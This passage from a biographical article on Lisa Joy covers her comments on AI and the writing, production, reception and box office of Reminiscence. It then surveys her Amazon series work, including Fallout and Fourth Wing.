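Joy was in Lille that month as president of the international jury at the television festival Series Mania. In her talk there on 22 March, she said that *Westworld* had been science fiction when it started and was now "much more like a documentary film". Screen Daily and The Hollywood Reporter covered the talk. We Are Actors' *‘Westworld’ Showrunner Lisa Joy on How A.I. is Turning the Sci-Fi Show* is a repost of The Hollywood Reporter's article, which Winter Is Coming also drew on. Joy had already described the show's subject as close to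 "science without fiction" in GamesBeat's *Westworld raises uncomfortable questions about A.I., VR, and video games*, published just before the first episode.

Her latest known remarks on AI date from that visit. Nolan has continued to discuss the subject in interviews with Semafor in 2025 and on WIRED's *Big Intv* in 2026, but his answers are not evidence of what Joy thinks now.

Governments and companies have since taken up both of her questions, about legislation and about what people might owe machines. The European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to restrict and fine providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2026, The Next Web reported that month. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a ban on sustained, needless cruelty towards its models, according to Business Standard. TechSpot reported in December that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman,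 had called protecting model welfare "very dangerous" because it would make the models hard to control.

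## Reminiscence and the work for Amazon, 2013–2026

Joy finished the script for *Reminiscence* while she and Nolan were planning *Westworld*, and the film reached cinemas about eight years later. It is the only feature film she has directed. Most of her later work has been for Amazon, usually as an executive producer on series that other people write and run.

### Writing with nothing to lose

Joy told Myers that she woke up with the idea one morning in New York, though she had been toying with something similar for television. She had recently found out that she was pregnant, which made it hard to join a writing staff, and the screenwriters' union had no maternity leave. People told her she would have to choose between writing and motherhood. She was afraid her career might be over, but she also felt she had nothing to lose. She dropped the television version because a network would have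 ruled out too much, and wrote a film to please herself without asking whether anybody would buy it.

Joy had the idea in her first trimester and finished the script in her second, in a "delirious burst". After some editing she sent it out, and Legendary Pictures bought it within two days. Myers called the price "a boatload of money", but neither of them gave the figure. The script then made the 2013 Black List, an annual survey of film executives' favourite unproduced scripts.

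Joy later told *Paste* that she had been unemployed at the time and expected to go back to being a lawyer. That can have been true for only part of the year, since HBO committed to the *Westworld* pilot in August. After the birth, the writer and producer Marti Noxon offered her a job on a new series, with a room set aside for the baby, but Joy turned it down because she was busy with *Westworld*.

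She told Myers that she had also thought about writing under a pseudonym because showing people her work terrified her. She gave up the idea because hardly anybody knew her name anyway. She didn't say whether the pseudonym would have been a man's name, but in the same interview she called the belief that women can't write men "nonsense".

### Exact memories

Nick Bannister (Hugh Jackman) runs a business in a flooded future Miami that lets people relive their pasts. The client lies in a tank while Bannister talks them back to a chosen moment, and the machine projects the memory as a hologram. Mae (Rebecca Ferguson), a lounge singer, hires him to find something she has lost. They fall in love, she disappears, and he repeatedly searches his memories of her for clues. His assistant, Watts (Newton), tries to stop him.

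Joy wanted to contrast ordinary memory with the machine's replays. Ordinary memory is hazy, she told Myers, and people fill its gaps to suit themselves. Someone who keeps retelling a funny story will add small embellishments and eventually be unable to separate them from what happened. The machine replays the moment exactly as the person experienced it. Joy could therefore set Bannister's recollection of an event beside the replay and use the differences to show the lies he tells himself. The script gave the two distinct looks so that an audience could tell them apart.

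The premise came from something Joy had heard at school, that an electrical charge applied to the brain during surgery can set off memories. She admitted she didn't know "how real that is". The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield heard such reports from a minority of his patients in the mid-twentieth century, but later psychologists argued that the patients were reconstructing scenes, much as people do in dreams. There is no good evidence that the brain stores a complete recording of a life. The film also departs from its own premise by letting onlookers walk around the holograms, since nobody's memory includes the far side of everything they saw.

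Even an exact memory can mislead Bannister, because it shows what Mae did in front of him but not why. He eventually learns that she had planned their first meeting. Joy told Myers that she wrote Mae from the viewpoint of a man observing a woman, with *Vertigo* in mind, and that the audience would have to dig for who Mae really was.

Joy based the structure of the Reminiscence script on the rondel, a short poem whose first two lines return at the end of the second stanza and again at the end of the third, sometimes with slight changes. She thought this resembled the way some memories keep drawing a person back. Bannister revisits scenes with Mae after learning more about her, so the same words and gestures take on another meaning.

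Joy's script ended with the words "The Middle" instead of "The End". In the film, Mae asks Bannister for a happy story that stops in the middle, and he tells her about Orpheus and Eurydice. Joy told Feldberg that people buy books on self-help, philosophy and meditation because they want to break the loops in their lives. Bannister finally chooses to stay in a loop, spending the rest of his life in the tank reliving his time with Mae.

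### From the page to Warner Bros.

Legendary did not make the film in the end. Joy had written the script for somebody else to direct, and she told Myers that some of the directors and producers who wanted it were her idols. She told *Paste* that she never pushed herself to direct. Nolan had talked her into directing her episode of *Westworld*, and doing it once made the job much less mysterious. She had found that in business and technology too, specialist vocabulary could make a woman feel she had no right to enter a field.

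Once Joy decided to direct *Reminiscence*, she moved the story to Miami and added the water. She had held off on both while another director might have wanted a different world. She told Paste that this was also when she "made it noir". She probably misremembered, because she had told Myers years earlier that classic noirs heavily influenced the script. She may instead have meant the look of the film.

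Joy cast Daniel Wu as the gangster Saint Joe, which let her write in the mixture of Chinese and English she speaks at home. She had talked to Wu about the Asian American experience and wanted to bring some of it into the part.

Warner Bros. approved the film while Joy was making the third season of *Westworld*, and Feldberg thinks she needed that show's success to get the film made. She rushed to finish the season's scripts before she left to prepare the film. Much of the *Westworld* crew came with her, including the cinematographer, production designer, costume designer and editor. Newton took the part of Watts only two weeks before filming, which began in 2019.

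In 2016, Universal chose Joy to write a new film version of *Battlestar Galactica*, the science fiction series about the survivors of a war with robots, with Francis Lawrence as the likely director. Some sources date the assignment to 2018, but in December of that year the studio hired Jay Basu to write a new draft. Joy has had no known part in the film since then. Simon Kinberg took over in 2020, and Universal has not released the film.

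### Reviews and takings

*Reminiscence* opened in American cinemas and on the streaming service HBO Max on 20 August 2021. Estimates of its budget range from $54 million to $68 million. It showed in more than 3,200 cinemas in the United States and Canada and took just under $2 million in its first weekend, at the time the worst opening for a release that wide. It earned about $4 million there in total and about $16 million worldwide. Cinemas keep roughly half of ticket sales, so the studio's share was probably around $8 million before advertising costs.

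Reviews were mixed to poor. Rotten Tomatoes counted a little over a third of them as favourable, and the average score on Metacritic was 46 out of 100. Critics generally liked the flooded city and the photography. They complained that the plot was overcomplicated, Bannister's narration was heavy, the romance was unconvincing and the film borrowed too obviously from older films.

Joy herself named *Blade Runner*, *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, *To Have and Have Not* and the novel *Slaughterhouse-Five* to Myers as influences on the script. She told Feldberg that the finished film also drew on *Out of the Past*, a 1947 noir with flashbacks and a narrator, and that individual scenes owed something to *Spirited Away* and *Oldboy*. The film's narration is part of the style she chose. She first watched noirs in her twenties, and thought that not knowing a genre's conventions too well left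 her freer to mix action, romance and ideas. A critic who had seen the same elements many times was less likely to find the mixture fresh.

The complaint about the romance is more serious because it concerns Joy's main aim, which was to start with the femme fatale of old noirs and gradually reveal a whole woman. The audience meets Mae almost entirely through Bannister's memories, and for much of the film there is little to know about her. Even Feldberg, whose profile is friendly, calls Mae "largely a cipher" and considers Watts the most complex character. Revealing Mae so gradually may have worked against Joy's aim, since viewers have to care about the search for her well before they have much reason to care about her.

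Joy's treatment of climate change worked better. She told Feldberg that it was part of the setting, "not an 'event'", and people in the film live with it, sleeping through the hot days and going out at night. Critics liked this setting most.

The effect of the release plan is harder to judge. Warner Bros. put all its 2021 films on HBO Max the day they reached American cinemas, at no extra charge to subscribers, and the Delta variant of the coronavirus was spreading that August. Both must have reduced ticket sales for *Reminiscence* somewhat. But *The Suicide Squad* had opened on the same terms two weeks earlier and took about $26 million in its first weekend. *PAW Patrol: The Movie*, which was also available to stream immediately, took about $13 million the weekend *Reminiscence* opened.

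*Those Who Wish Me Dead*, a Warner Bros. thriller with Angelina Jolie, is a fairer comparison because, unlike those films, it had no famous title to sell. It opened in May to about $3 million. Adults with no attachment to a series seem to have been the most likely to stay home. Before *Reminiscence* was released, Joy told *Paste* that original films were harder to get made because franchises come with built-in marketing.

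Foreign ticket sales are the best evidence that streaming was only part of the problem. HBO Max had not yet launched in most of Europe and Asia, so people there had to go to a cinema to see the film, yet it made only about $12 million abroad. The studio's share was half of ticket sales, so it would have needed more than $100 million in sales worldwide to cover even the lowest estimate of the budget. The pandemic and the streaming release probably made the failure much worse, but with those reviews the film would almost certainly have lost money in an ordinary year. The number of people who watched it on HBO Max is unknown.

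### The Amazon deal

Joy and Nolan signed an overall deal with Amazon before she filmed *Reminiscence*. Under this kind of contract, a studio pays for a writer's or company's work over several years. The deal became public on 5 April 2019. In August 2021, Feldberg wrote that it was "said to be worth" $150 million over five years. The contract is not public, so the figure is an estimate from press reports. It would normally exclude the cost of making the programmes.

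The couple agreed to leave Warner Bros. Television, the studio that made *Westworld*, and write and produce original series for Amazon, which would pay them over the term of the deal. Under such an overall deal, a studio normally gets first claim on new television ideas but does not have to make any of them. The couple could still finish existing work, and they stayed with *Westworld* until it ended. In 2021 they were also developing *The Son*, an HBO crime series with Jake Gyllenhaal and the director Denis Villeneuve, but it has not appeared.

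A five-year term would have ended in 2024. The projects Amazon announced in 2026 presumably depend on an extension or on separate contracts.

| Series | Joy's role | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *The Peripheral* | Executive producer | Cancelled in 2023 after one season |
| *Fallout* | Executive producer, director of one episode | Two seasons shown, a third ordered |
| *Fourth Wing* | Executive producer, director of the first episode | Ordered and leads cast, not yet filmed |
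| *Jem and the Holograms* | Executive producer | In development when last reported, in June |

The title of executive producer is a poor guide to how much somebody did. Rebecca Yarros, who wrote the *Fourth Wing* novels, shares the title with Joy on the adaptation. In November 2026 she told readers that executive producers' powers can differ greatly depending on their contracts, according to Winter Is Coming's *Rebecca Yarros explains why she doesn't have the final say* (2026). Yarros said that on *Fourth Wing* she gets to be in the room and hear what the decisions are.

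### *The Peripheral* and *Fallout*

*The Peripheral* began in October 2022 and ran for eight episodes. Scott B. Smith adapted it from a novel by William Gibson. Chloë Grace Moretz plays a young woman who thinks she is testing a virtual reality game but is actually operating a robot body in London, decades in the future. The idea is close to *Westworld*, but Joy neither wrote nor directed any of the episodes. Amazon ordered a second season in February 2023 but withdrew the order that August, during the Hollywood writers' and actors' strikes. Press reports attributed the cancellation to delays caused by the strikes.

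*Fallout* has been far more successful. It is based on a series of video games about the survivors of a nuclear war, some of whom have lived in underground vaults for generations. Kilter and the games' publisher, Bethesda, announced the adaptation in July 2020. A year later, Feldberg expected Joy and Nolan to be its creators, but that credit went to Geneva Robertson-Dworet and Graham Wagner, who ran the first season. Nolan directed the first three episodes. The series started in April 2024, and Amazon said that 65 million people had watched it within sixteen days, but did not explain how much a person had to watch to be counted.

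Joy directed "The Other Player", the sixth episode of *Fallout*'s second season, and Amazon released it in January 2026. It was the first television episode she had directed since "The Riddle of the Sphinx" in 2018, and again someone else wrote the script. Amazon had ordered a third season in May 2025, before the second began.

### *Fourth Wing* and *Jem and the Holograms*

With *Fourth Wing*, Joy moves from science fiction to fantasy. Yarros's novels follow Violet Sorrengail, a 20-year-old whose mother forces her into a brutal college for dragon riders. The actor Michael B. Jordan, another executive producer, announced the series at Amazon's annual presentation to advertisers in May 2026, according to TheWrap's *‘Fourth Wing’ Series Greenlit at Prime Video*. The announcement also named Joy as director of the first episode. Directors of first episodes usually help decide how a series will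 look, so the job is likely to give her more influence than directing a later episode would.

Meredith Averill is the showrunner, replacing the first, Moira Walley-Beckett, who left in 2025, according to Griffin (2026) in *Fourth Wing series finally casts Violet and Xaden*. Averill is also adapting the novels, so Joy will again direct someone else's script. In October 2026, Amazon confirmed Esther McGregor and Emilio Sakraya as the leads but gave no release date.

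The *Fourth Wing* series may film in Vancouver from 5 April to 8 November 2027. Winter Is Coming's *Fourth Wing TV series reportedly locks in filming window* (2026) takes these dates from Screen Rant, which cited a production list from the Directors Guild of Canada. Dates on such lists often change. The site itself guesses that the series will appear in the summer or autumn of 2028.

*Jem and the Holograms* is at a much earlier stage. The original was a 1980s cartoon about a record company owner who becomes a rock star with the help of a computer that projects holograms. Seitz (2026) reports in *'Jem and the Holograms' Live-Action Series in the Works at Amazon* that Amazon has closed a deal with the toy company Hasbro for a live-action series. Joy is to be an executive producer alongside Nolan, their Kilter colleague Athena Wickham and Hasbro's Gabriel Marano. The June report described the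 series as in development, meaning Amazon was paying for preparatory work but had not yet agreed to make the show.
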